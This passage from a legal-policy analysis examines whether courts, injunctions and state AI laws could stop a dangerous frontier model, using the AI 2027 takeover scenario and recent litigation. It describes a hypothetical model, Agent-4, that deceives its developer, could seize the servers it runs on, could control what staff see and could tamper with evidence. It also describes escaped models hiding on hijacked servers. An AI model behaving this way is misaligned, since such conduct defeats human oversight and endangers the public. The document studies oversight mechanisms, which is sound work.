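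A successful challenge might remove only part of SB 53. The public risk assessments seem most vulnerable. The incident reports seem less vulnerable because a report that a model escaped on a certain date is closer to a plain fact, as do the whistleblower protections because they require notices to employees but no public statement. In a case like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the incident reports and whistleblower protections would matter more than the published framework.

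Three other grounds look weaker:

- **Interstate commerce.** The Constitution limits state laws that discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. xAI made this argument in Colorado, National Law Review (2026) reported. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats local and out-of-state developers alike, so its nationwide effects would probably not be enough to defeat it.
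- **Vagueness.** A law must tell people clearly enough what it requires. Bernal rejected this objection to "high-level summary" because the statute lists what to include. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers could still argue over words such as "materially", but courts tolerate some uncertainty.
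- **Federal preemption.** A valid federal statute or regulation overrides conflicting state law. In August 2025 the judge in *Kohls* used a federal statute protecting online platforms to strike down California's companion law on removing election deepfakes. Congress has not enacted a comparable statute on frontier safety, so preemption is a weak argument for now.

A bipartisan draft bill from two House members would require large developers to address catastrophic risks, but would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording could cover SB 53, but it would be harder to apply to a suit under consumer-protection or nuisance law, because those laws apply to every industry.

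### The administration's campaign against state AI laws

*AI 2027* lists overriding state legislation as one of the favors the White House could do for OpenBrain. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot override a state statute without authority from Congress or the Constitution, so the government still needs a court to block these laws.

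The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January 9 memo, created a group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation. The memo lists interstate commerce, preemption by federal regulations, and any other illegality as grounds for a challenge.

The Justice Department first acted in Colorado, where it moved to join xAI's suit on April 24 (Justice Department, 2026). It argued that the AI Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its view, the law made companies discriminate by requiring them to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while it exempted some discrimination that promotes diversity. The announcement quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but does not mention the new Task Force, so it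 is unclear how much of the work that group did.

In August the Justice Department supported xAI in Minnesota by filing a statement of interest, which lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department cited the executive order and argued that the state defines intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported the department's claim that a picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool could break Minnesota's law. The department also warned that excessive state regulation could harm national security.

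Neither filing concerned a frontier-safety law. The equal protection argument would not apply to SB 53, which has no provisions on race or sex, but the national security argument could. Courts usually take national security claims seriously, as the Navy's win in *Winter* shows, so a federal official's statement that SB 53 weakens the country against China would help a developer challenging the law.

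In November 2026, the Justice Department formed a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The federal government might still oppose state rules on how companies train models, even while it prosecutes AI misuse.

### Who benefits from an injunction after *Trump v. CASA*

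In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, and several federal judges blocked the policy nationwide. The Supreme Court narrowed those orders on June 27, 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*. It held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop a government from enforcing a policy against anyone. Under the ruling, an injunction should go no further than giving complete relief to the people who sued.

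If one developer won an injunction against SB 53 in federal court, California could normally keep enforcing the law against other developers. In Minnesota, for example, xAI asked the trial judge to bar enforcement only "against xAI". A single defeat therefore does less damage to a state, but other companies could quickly file similar suits. A trade association can also sue for its members, and the *CASA* decision left class actions available. Colorado's agreement paused enforcement against every company, which a contested order probably could not have done.

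*CASA* would limit an order against a training run less. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, gave the example of someone who sues a neighbor over loud music. The judge can help the plaintiff only by making the neighbor turn it down, which also benefits everyone else on the street. Halting a dangerous training run would protect the public in the same way, because a developer cannot stop the run for one plaintiff and continue it for everyone else. The decision also does not bind the state judges hearing the cases against OpenAI, because it interprets the powers of federal courts.

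### Is it easier to stop a safety law than a training run?

The legal standards favor the developer. It can challenge a law before the state enforces it, as long as there is a credible threat that the state will. It can use the text of the statute as evidence, so it doesn't need leaked documents. If it shows that the law probably violates the First Amendment, judges usually treat the harm as irreparable, because the Supreme Court has held that even a brief loss of free speech cannot be remedied later. The state then has to justify the law.

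Someone trying to stop a training run starts in a much weaker position. The evidence may be secret, and the *Winter* test puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff, who therefore loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In a free speech case under strict scrutiny, the state would lose on such evidence because it has to prove that its restriction is necessary.

The measured times show a smaller difference. The six contested rulings in the first table came between 15 and 278 days after the suits were filed, with a median of about 67. Musk waited 211 days after his federal complaint for a ruling on an injunction against OpenAI, but more than half of that time passed before he requested the injunction. In California, xAI waited 47 days for a ruling on its motion, which it filed on January 16 according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).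 Florida's motion against OpenAI had been pending for 46 days in mid-November. These cases are too few and too different to prove that courts handle one kind of request faster.

The gap looks larger when measured by success rate. Judges initially granted injunctions in four of the six contested cases, while Musk's request failed and the 2026 requests to restrict training had produced no order by mid-November. But none of the four injunctions concerned a frontier-safety law. Three concerned children's use of technology or political speech, and the fourth concerned app stores. Only one of the six cases, xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law, involved a law regulating how developers describe their training, and xAI lost its request for an injunction.

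States also have a strong argument on appeal that a nonprofit suing a developer lacks. Several Supreme Court opinions treat a state's inability to enforce its own law as irreparable harm, which helps explain why appeals courts suspended the injunctions in Florida and Texas.

Timing could help California as well. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months by December 2026, so a developer that claimed an emergency would have to explain the delay. The same problem might arise in a challenge to the RAISE Act, even though it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the trial judge in Minnesota counted xAI's delay from the day the state enacted its law. A new enforcement action might give a company a better reason for urgency.

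Defenders of these injunctions would say the difference in standards is deliberate. The First Amendment restrains governments because officials can use a real danger as a reason to silence critics. In *Kohls*, the judge wrote that California's law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", because it could punish obvious parody shortly before an election. Upholding the law would not have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

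This reply is persuasive for parody and political speech, but much less so for a company's description of its safety tests. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free speech organization's brief supporting California against xAI. The brief argues that judges should review accurate disclosures about commercial products more leniently, partly because AI companies control much of the information about their own systems. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, SB 53 will be easier to defend. New York is under a different appeals court, which would not have to follow that ruling.

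States that want to reduce the risk can require developers to disclose facts, such as which tests they ran and whether a model escaped, instead of opinions about how dangerous the model is. They can also regulate conduct directly. Requiring developers to test dangerous models offline would demand more of them than requiring a published report, but it might raise a smaller First Amendment problem. Legislatures have tended to choose transparency requirements because they seem milder, which has made their laws easier to challenge as compelled speech.

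An injunction against SB 53 would also leave the older laws in place. If a developer had won that injunction before the first strong evidence against Agent-4 appeared, California might have lost its right to a prompt incident report, but it could still have issued a subpoena or sued under its Unfair Competition Law. The state would then have relied on the slower methods it used after the Hugging Face attack.

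## Would a court order hold against a secret or government-backed AI project?

In *AI 2027*, the White House helps run OpenBrain's project from October 2027, so a judge who ordered the company to stop using Agent-4 would also be ruling against the government. American judges sometimes rule against the President on national security, and they can do it within weeks. But in the two best examples, companies were fighting the government. Someone trying to stop a project that both the company and the government wanted would have a much harder case.

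### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Hegseth said he would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

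Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter designating Anthropic a supply chain risk reached the company on March 4. The Pentagon had never given an American company this label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On the morning of March 4, a senior Pentagon official also emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

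Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 procurement law, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day. The dates below for the Washington case come from Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
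|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| March 11 | | Anthropic asks the court to suspend the designation |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin grants a preliminary injunction | |
| April 8 | | Judges refuse to suspend it but speed up the case |
| May 19 | | Hearing |
| July 30 | Hearing | |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic | |
| September 25 | | Judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
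| October 13 | | Anthropic requests a rehearing |

Lin's injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the President's announcement. It blocked the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two designations, but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from someone else. The government appealed without requesting an emergency stay and obeyed the injunction for more than five months. The suit had also made government lawyers narrow the ban. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, although Hegseth had announced that they could not.

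In August, Lin held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but later backed away from the claim that the company could reach a model already running on Pentagon systems. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. She agreed that judges owe the government deference on security, but wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

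The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority in September as saying that security judgments call for "more deference". CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that restricted models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

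The two courts applied different definitions. The statute in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit majority held that a company can be a risk under the 2018 law even if it means well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment, while the majority thought the reason was that Anthropic had refused to accept a contract term.

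There is a reasonable argument for the majority's view. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that the law was aimed at deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. That is worrying for AI safety because it would punish a developer for limiting what its model may do.

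In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling on its Pentagon label gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

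Lin's speed is encouraging for a plaintiff in a takeover scenario, because seventeen days would fit easily between the committee's vote on Agent-4 and the point of no return. But Anthropic knew exactly what the government had done to it and still won only half of what it wanted, because the second designation remained in force throughout. A government that can find two legal grounds for an action can lose on one and continue under the other.

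The majority's reasoning could also apply to a dangerous model. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability is enough to justify removal, a Defense Secretary who distrusted Agent-4 could remove it from military systems without proving that it was plotting anything. But OpenBrain could still use it for research. And a Defense Secretary who wanted to keep Agent-4 would ask judges for the same deference, much as the government did in the case over *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article.

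### The steel seizure of 1952

American steelworkers planned to strike on April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons, so on the evening of April 8 he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home that night, but another judge refused them a temporary restraining order the next day. On April 29, Judge David Pine granted them a preliminary injunction.

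The appeals court suspended Pine's order after about a day, by a vote of five to four. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and ruled against Truman, six to three, on June 2. By then the government had held the mills for 55 days. Truman disagreed with the decision but gave the mills back at once, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to act, even in wartime. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies during strikes and decided against it.

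*Youngstown* also shows how to avoid the difficulty of suing a president. The companies instead sued Sawyer, who had to carry out the seizure. Lin relied on this precedent in August when the government objected that she could not rule against Trump. She answered that Trump was not a party and that her order would stop agencies from acting on his directive.

In *AI 2027*, the rival companies that lose their data centers could have brought a case like *Youngstown* if the government had not bought them off. OpenBrain could not, because it agrees to the government's role. *Youngstown* protects companies from a government that takes their property without legal authority, but it offers little to an outsider who objects to a voluntary partnership.

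### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to fill defense orders ahead of other work. A president who acts under it can claim the congressional authority that Truman lacked. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no judge had to decide whether the Act could force a developer to remove safety limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms and that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. The government could have replied that it wanted the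 same model under a different contract. The Commerce Department could also rewrite its rules.

In *AI 2027*, the President makes OpenBrain's rivals sell the company most of their computing power. The Defense Production Act's power to allocate facilities comes closest to covering this. But the Act once contained a separate power to take property, which Congress let expire in 1953, so the rivals would have a good argument that a forced sale needs a new law.

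The Act could also protect OpenBrain from lawsuits, because it exempts anyone complying with an order under it from liability for damages or penalties. That clause does not mention injunctions, but a state judge could not forbid something that a valid federal order required. If the White House ordered OpenBrain to keep Agent-4 running for national defense, a plaintiff would first have to get that order struck down.

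### Secret evidence and immune contractors

The federal government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit by claiming the state-secrets privilege. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, sometimes without examining the evidence. If the judge accepts the claim, the plaintiff can't get the evidence, however much they need it.

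*Reynolds* itself is a reason to distrust government claims of secrecy. Three widows wanted the Air Force's report on a bomber crash that had killed their husbands, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold it. When the report became public about half a century later, it described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret.

The state secrets privilege can protect private companies too. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary for allegedly arranging the CIA flights that took them abroad to be tortured. The government intervened, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five because the company could not defend itself without risking the disclosure of state secrets.

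A leak would not necessarily help a plaintiff. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a detainee wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about a secret prison in Poland, which journalists and a European court had already described. The Supreme Court held that the government could still refuse to confirm the prison's location. The Defense Secretary in *AI 2027* could make the same argument about Agent-4's test results after the *New York Times* printed the leaked memo. A plaintiff could use public evidence, but might never get OpenBrain to confirm it.

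The judge could examine the results in private, and probably should in such a case. But the plaintiff's lawyers and experts would need security clearances to help, and the executive branch decides who gets those.

Federal contractors have further protections against suits under state law:

- **Following instructions.** A contractor that does what the government validly told it to do generally shares some of the government's protection from damages claims. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a drowned helicopter pilot, the Supreme Court held that a military supplier can escape liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. OpenBrain would lose this defense if it had hidden its evidence about Agent-4 from the Pentagon.
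- **Federal operations.** States cannot regulate the federal government, and that rule can cover its contractors. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not close private immigration detention centers, because this would control how the federal government detains people. OpenBrain would say the same of a California order against a model it was running for the Pentagon.
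- **Removal.** A company that acts under a federal officer's direction can move a state case to federal court if it has a plausible federal defense. This works even against a state government, so OpenBrain could succeed where OpenAI failed in Florida.

These defenses cover only work done for the government. California's suit over OpenAI's badly contained tests concerns the company's own research, and OpenAI could not defeat it just because some agencies use ChatGPT. A state would therefore do better to sue while a project is still commercial than after the White House has joined it.

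### Who obeys, and how long disobedience can last

A judge enforces an injunction through contempt, which takes two forms. The same act can lead to both.

| | Civil contempt | Criminal contempt |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make someone obey, or to compensate the other side | To punish past disobedience |
| Usual proof in federal court | Clear and convincing evidence | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt |
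| Typical penalty | Fines or jail until the person complies | A fixed fine or jail term |
| Who pursues it | Usually the other side | A federal prosecutor, or a private lawyer the judge appoints |
| Presidential pardon | Generally not available | Available for contempt of a federal court, but not of a state court |

Civil fines can work within days when the order is simple. In February 2023 a federal judge ordered Twitter to give prosecutors data from Trump's account, and set a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay that doubled every day after that. Twitter finished complying in three days and owed $350,000. After n days, such a fine totals

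$50,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

On day 24 the fine would reach about $839 billion, close to OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion. An appeals court would surely step in before then, but no developer could treat the fine as a business expense.

A company can resist a court order that leaves room for argument, as Apple did in a suit brought by the game company Epic. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's case, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to cheaper ways to pay. The order took effect on January 16, 2024, after appeals. Apple then let developers link to other payment options but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the resulting sales, which left developers little reason to use the links.

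Epic complained in March 2024. On April 30, 2025, 413 days after that complaint and 470 days after the order took effect, Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had willfully violated the injunction and that one of its executives had lied under oath. She referred Apple and the executive to federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt. Much of the delay came from disputes over internal documents, which eventually showed that Apple knew what it was doing. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but eased part of the penalty.

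Apple's violation was public from the start because every developer could see the commission, but nobody outside OpenBrain could see whether researchers were still using Agent-4. A judge would need an independent monitor with access to the company's servers and records of computer use. On a classified project, the monitor would also need a security clearance. Without a monitor, the company could probably ignore an order for longer than the two or three months that *AI 2027* leaves after the vote.

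Courts have even less control over the government. Judges rely on US marshals to make arrests, and the marshals belong to the Justice Department. Fining an agency raises hard questions about the government's immunity, and the money would come from the public anyway. In March 2025 federal judge James Boasberg ordered officials not to hand over Venezuelan detainees they were flying to El Salvador, but the officials handed them over. A month later he found probable cause for criminal contempt, and the dispute went back and forth in the appeals court for the rest of the year.

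Available figures suggest this was not an isolated problem. The *Washington Post* examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the Trump administration by July 2025. In 57 of them, about a third, officials faced accusations of defying or frustrating the court. In January 2026, Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 court orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. The following month, government lawyers in New Jersey admitted more than 50 violations in roughly 550 immigration cases.

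The *Post* counted accusations, some of which may have been wrong, and the other counts come from immigration detention, where an overloaded agency was missing deadlines in hundreds of cases. An order about one famous AI project would be harder to overlook. The government also obeyed Lin's injunction, even though the President had made the dispute personal. But the Pentagon gave up little by obeying, because the other designation remained in force. A White House that believed it was in a race with China would have a much stronger reason to evade an order to shut down Agent-4.

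### Whom an order reaches

Under Rule 65, a federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone who knows about the order and acts with them. State rules are similar. OpenBrain therefore couldn't avoid an injunction by handing Agent-4 to a subsidiary or asking a contractor to run it.

If the Pentagon had its own copy and decided on its own to use it, an order against OpenBrain alone might not be enough. A state judge generally cannot give orders to a federal agency, so the plaintiff would have to sue the Pentagon in federal court and face all the deference described above.

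Rivals are free to continue unless someone sues them too, and that was true long before *Trump v. CASA* narrowed federal injunctions. An American judge could restrict a foreign developer's business in the United States or freeze its assets there, but could not in practice stop a training run in China. OpenBrain's Chinese competitor is about two months behind when the committee votes, so the 46-day halt in the earlier example would use up about three-quarters of OpenBrain's lead.

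An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot hold it in contempt. If a model has escaped, a judge can only order people or companies to act. A company that cannot comply has a defense to civil contempt, so an order to "regain control" might achieve nothing. The judge could more usefully order the developer to shut down its own servers, hand over whatever would help investigators recognize the model, and warn the companies that might be hosting copies.

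Courts have issued orders against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of one called Waledac. A federal judge in Virginia issued a temporary restraining order without first notifying them, and the company that runs the .com registry cut off 277 domains they used to control the botnet. A plaintiff could likewise ask a judge to order cloud companies to disconnect the accounts running an escaped model. The All Writs Act, a federal statute, also lets judges issue some orders to third parties whose cooperation they need to enforce a ruling.

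A court order to shut down copies of an AI would work only if someone knew where the copies were and their hosts were under an American court's jurisdiction. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took days to learn that it had lost control of its agents. Agent-2, an AI in the scenario *AI 2027*, could probably hack into new servers and hide there, so a judge might have no company to name in the order.

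## Where could a court case change the course of a takeover scenario?

In *AI 2027*, a court could reach Agent-4 in October 2027 more easily than it could reach an escaped model, because Agent-4 still runs in OpenBrain's data centers and officials have already agreed to set up an emergency shutdown system for them. A lawsuit would also have to influence only one close decision. The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes. *AI 2027* attributes the slowdown to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears.

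### October 2027 with a lawsuit added

Until the leak, only insiders know about the safety team's memo. The *New York Times* article then makes public the warning signs and Agent-4's extreme scores on tests of bioweapons knowledge and persuasion. Outsiders still don't have the test results themselves.

California's attorney general would be the best-placed plaintiff, because a state doesn't have to show that it was personally injured or post a bond. A nonprofit could also file in California state court if it had already spent staff time responding to OpenBrain's conduct. Rival companies have the money and a motive to sue. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, they lobby in July for rules to slow OpenBrain but fail because the President supports it. They could sue in federal court over OpenBrain safety claims that drew customers away from them, though this might invite similar suits against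 them.

The safety-minded employees whom OpenBrain fires around May, five months before the leak, might have a case. California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from retaliating against employees they believe may report a violation. But OpenBrain fires them while carrying out a Pentagon requirement for security clearances, and judges rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

Suppose that California sues. *AI 2027* gives no dates within October, so the dates here are invented.

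| October 2027 | Events in *AI 2027* | California's move | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The *Times* reports the memo | Issues a subpoena and tells OpenBrain to keep its records | OpenBrain calls the evidence circumstantial |
| 4–7 | Congress issues subpoenas; foreign leaders demand a pause | Collects sworn statements from former employees | The White House warns staff that the test results are classified |
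| 8 | | Sues in San Francisco Superior Court and requests a TRO | OpenBrain argues that a halt would give China the lead |
| 12 | | Wins a narrow TRO: OpenBrain must keep frozen copies of Agent-4, its logs and the test results | OpenBrain complies |
| 13 | The White House expands its contract and creates the Oversight Committee | Can no longer go to the state judge | OpenBrain moves the case to federal court as a government contractor |
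| 18–22 | Worried researchers brief the committee | Asks the federal judge to return the case, or else to forbid using Agent-4 to design its successor | The Justice Department supports OpenBrain and claims state secrets |
| 27 | | Gets the TRO extended on its last day | OpenBrain does not object to keeping records |
| 29 | The committee votes | Still has no ruling on Agent-4's successor | |

Even this timetable is optimistic. Florida was already suing OpenAI when the company announced the Hugging Face attack, but the state did not ask for an order restricting new models until 69 days later.

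The order on October 12 is much narrower than a halt because it has to match a violation that California can prove quickly. The easiest violation to prove is a missing incident report under SB 53, and a judge could readily order the company to preserve evidence related to it. To stop the research, California would probably have to rely on public nuisance law and show that Agent-4 was likely to cause serious harm.

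Florida's attorney general has already tried a broader argument. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report the state's view that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology. California could make the same argument about OpenBrain with better evidence, since OpenBrain's safety team wanted to shelve the model. It could also quote the White House, which announces in the scenario that OpenBrain was previously out of control. But the White House also says in that announcement that the government has fixed the problem, which would weaken California's argument.

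The narrow order could still be valuable because it would save the frozen copies that outside researchers question in the slowdown ending. The researchers would need permission to use them.

However, Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could probably take over some of the servers it runs on and control what staff see. Agent-4 would therefore be responsible for protecting the evidence from its own tampering. Perez warns that AI agents can corrupt the evidence people need to decide whether to stop them. A judge who understood this would order OpenBrain to store the copies on machines that Agent-4 could not reach.

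When the committee votes, the parties are still arguing about which court should hear the case, what the state may see, and whether state law can restrict a model that the Pentagon uses. The suit can influence the vote only indirectly. Company executives on the committee know they may have to explain their votes under oath, and two of them might decide a pause is easier to defend.

They might also look for a settlement. In the scenario, the chief executive proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring for Agent-4 as a compromise. In the race ending, such fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem. California could easily accept them in a court-approved settlement and announce a victory.

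### The same crisis with conditions set in 2026

A state would have more leverage in October 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's revenue that year at $35 billion and its computing costs at $40 billion, so the company presumably needs investors. The Pentagon is only beginning to expand its contracts with the company. Suppose that OpenBrain needs California's consent to a restructuring, as OpenAI did in 2025. (A state could seek similar terms by threatening to challenge a merger, but a license to train models would require a new law.)

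California could demand that OpenBrain send it, within three days, any internal memo warning that a model is deceptive. The company would also agree to stop using that model to design other models while outside researchers examined it. A clause naming the San Francisco court would reduce later arguments about where to sue.

The wording would matter a lot. In the scenario, OpenBrain promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British know nothing about its internal models. California would have to cover internal use explicitly. It should also make the memo the trigger, rather than proof of deception, because OpenBrain's leaders could deny for weeks that anyone had proved deception.

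If the safety team wrote its memo on September 15, 2027, California would have it by September 18. That is 41 days before the invented date of the vote. Outside researchers in the slowdown ending need less than a month to expose Agent-4, so they could finish before the vote. If OpenBrain refused to pause, California could show a judge a signed promise and ask for an order against one specific act.

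The White House could still defeat the plan. By the summer of 2027, anyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance, which the government could deny to California's lawyers and experts. The President could also use the Defense Production Act to order OpenBrain to continue. But publicly overriding a signed safety agreement would probably be harder politically than supporting a company against a new lawsuit.

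### What the chances might look like

A lawsuit after the leak changes the outcome only if five things happen. Evidence gets out (E), someone with standing files (F), an order comes in time (O), the company complies (C), and this alters the outcome (A). The chance of all five is

P(E) × P(F given E) × P(O given E, F) × P(C given E, F, O) × P(A given E, F, O, C)

The numbers below are invented. The order in question forbids using Agent-4 for research, so the narrow order to keep records does not count.

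| Step | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Optimistic ÷ pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence gets out before the vote | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Someone with standing files within days | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| An order comes in time | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| The company obeys, and no higher court lifts the order too soon | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| The halt alters the outcome | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| All five | 6.9% | 0.02% | 346 |

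The chance of getting an order in time accounts for the largest part of the gap between the pessimistic and optimistic totals. Raising that figure alone from 5 to 40 percent multiplies the pessimistic total by eight, to 0.16 percent. In the optimistic column, the last step matters just as much, because raising either 40 percent figure to 100 percent would bring the total to about 17 percent. A faster court would therefore achieve little unless somebody used the halt to examine the model.

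The last step is also easy to overestimate, because the committee is most likely to slow down by itself when the evidence is strong, which is also when judges are most likely to act. A court changes the outcome only when the evidence persuades a judge but not six committee members.

A suit could also change two votes even if the court issued no order. If it had a 10 percent chance of doing so in that case, and the resulting halt had the same 40 percent chance of altering the outcome, this would add about 1.3 percentage points to the optimistic total.

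Conditions from 2026 would make the later steps more likely to succeed. If they raised the chance of a timely halt from 40 to 70 percent and the chance that the halt alters the outcome from 40 to 50 percent, the overall chance would be 15 percent, with the other optimistic figures unchanged. But a state would first need a deal to bargain over and would have to write the right terms. If the chance of both happening were 30 percent, the overall chance would fall to 4.5 percent. The early route works better for a company that needs a state's consent, but many companies will never need it.

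### Reasons to leave courts out

Agent-4's speed supports the scenario's claim that courts are too slow. By September, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week. At that rate, it would make roughly four years of progress in the four weeks between the invented dates for the leak and the vote, and another three during the typical three-week wait between a TRO and a preliminary injunction. A judge could therefore be ruling on evidence about a model that OpenBrain had already replaced.

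*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that judges and juries would write the first standards for AI with "no particular expertise on the topic", and argues that nobody can predict what legal rules they will produce. Both objections are mainly about liability for damages, but a judge deciding in October whether Agent-4 is plotting would have even less time to learn about AI.

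Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of the harms AI causes. *Visible to the Court* compared 559 federal opinions involving AI with a public database of AI incidents and found large gaps between the harms people reported and those they litigated. The cases courts decided depended more on what existing statutes cover than on where AI had caused harm. A model that deceives its developer may be dangerous even if no existing statute covers the deception well.

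Perez's data suggest that legal authority might not be the missing piece. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 AI incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of these, nothing stopped the harmful system. For deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, people usually had some practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms and AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system. Most of these incidents are everyday ones, so they are weak evidence about a case like Agent-4.

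The executive branch can get a model withdrawn faster than any plaintiff could rely on a court to do it. According to Perez, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take Fable down, and it withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality.

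### Reasons to include them

The executive branch can act quickly, but that helps only if it wants to stop the project. In *AI 2027*, it joins the project instead, and its representatives sit on the committee that votes to continue. Judges and state attorneys general are not on that committee and do not need the President's permission to act. Their independence is the main argument for including them, though deference to national security weakens it.

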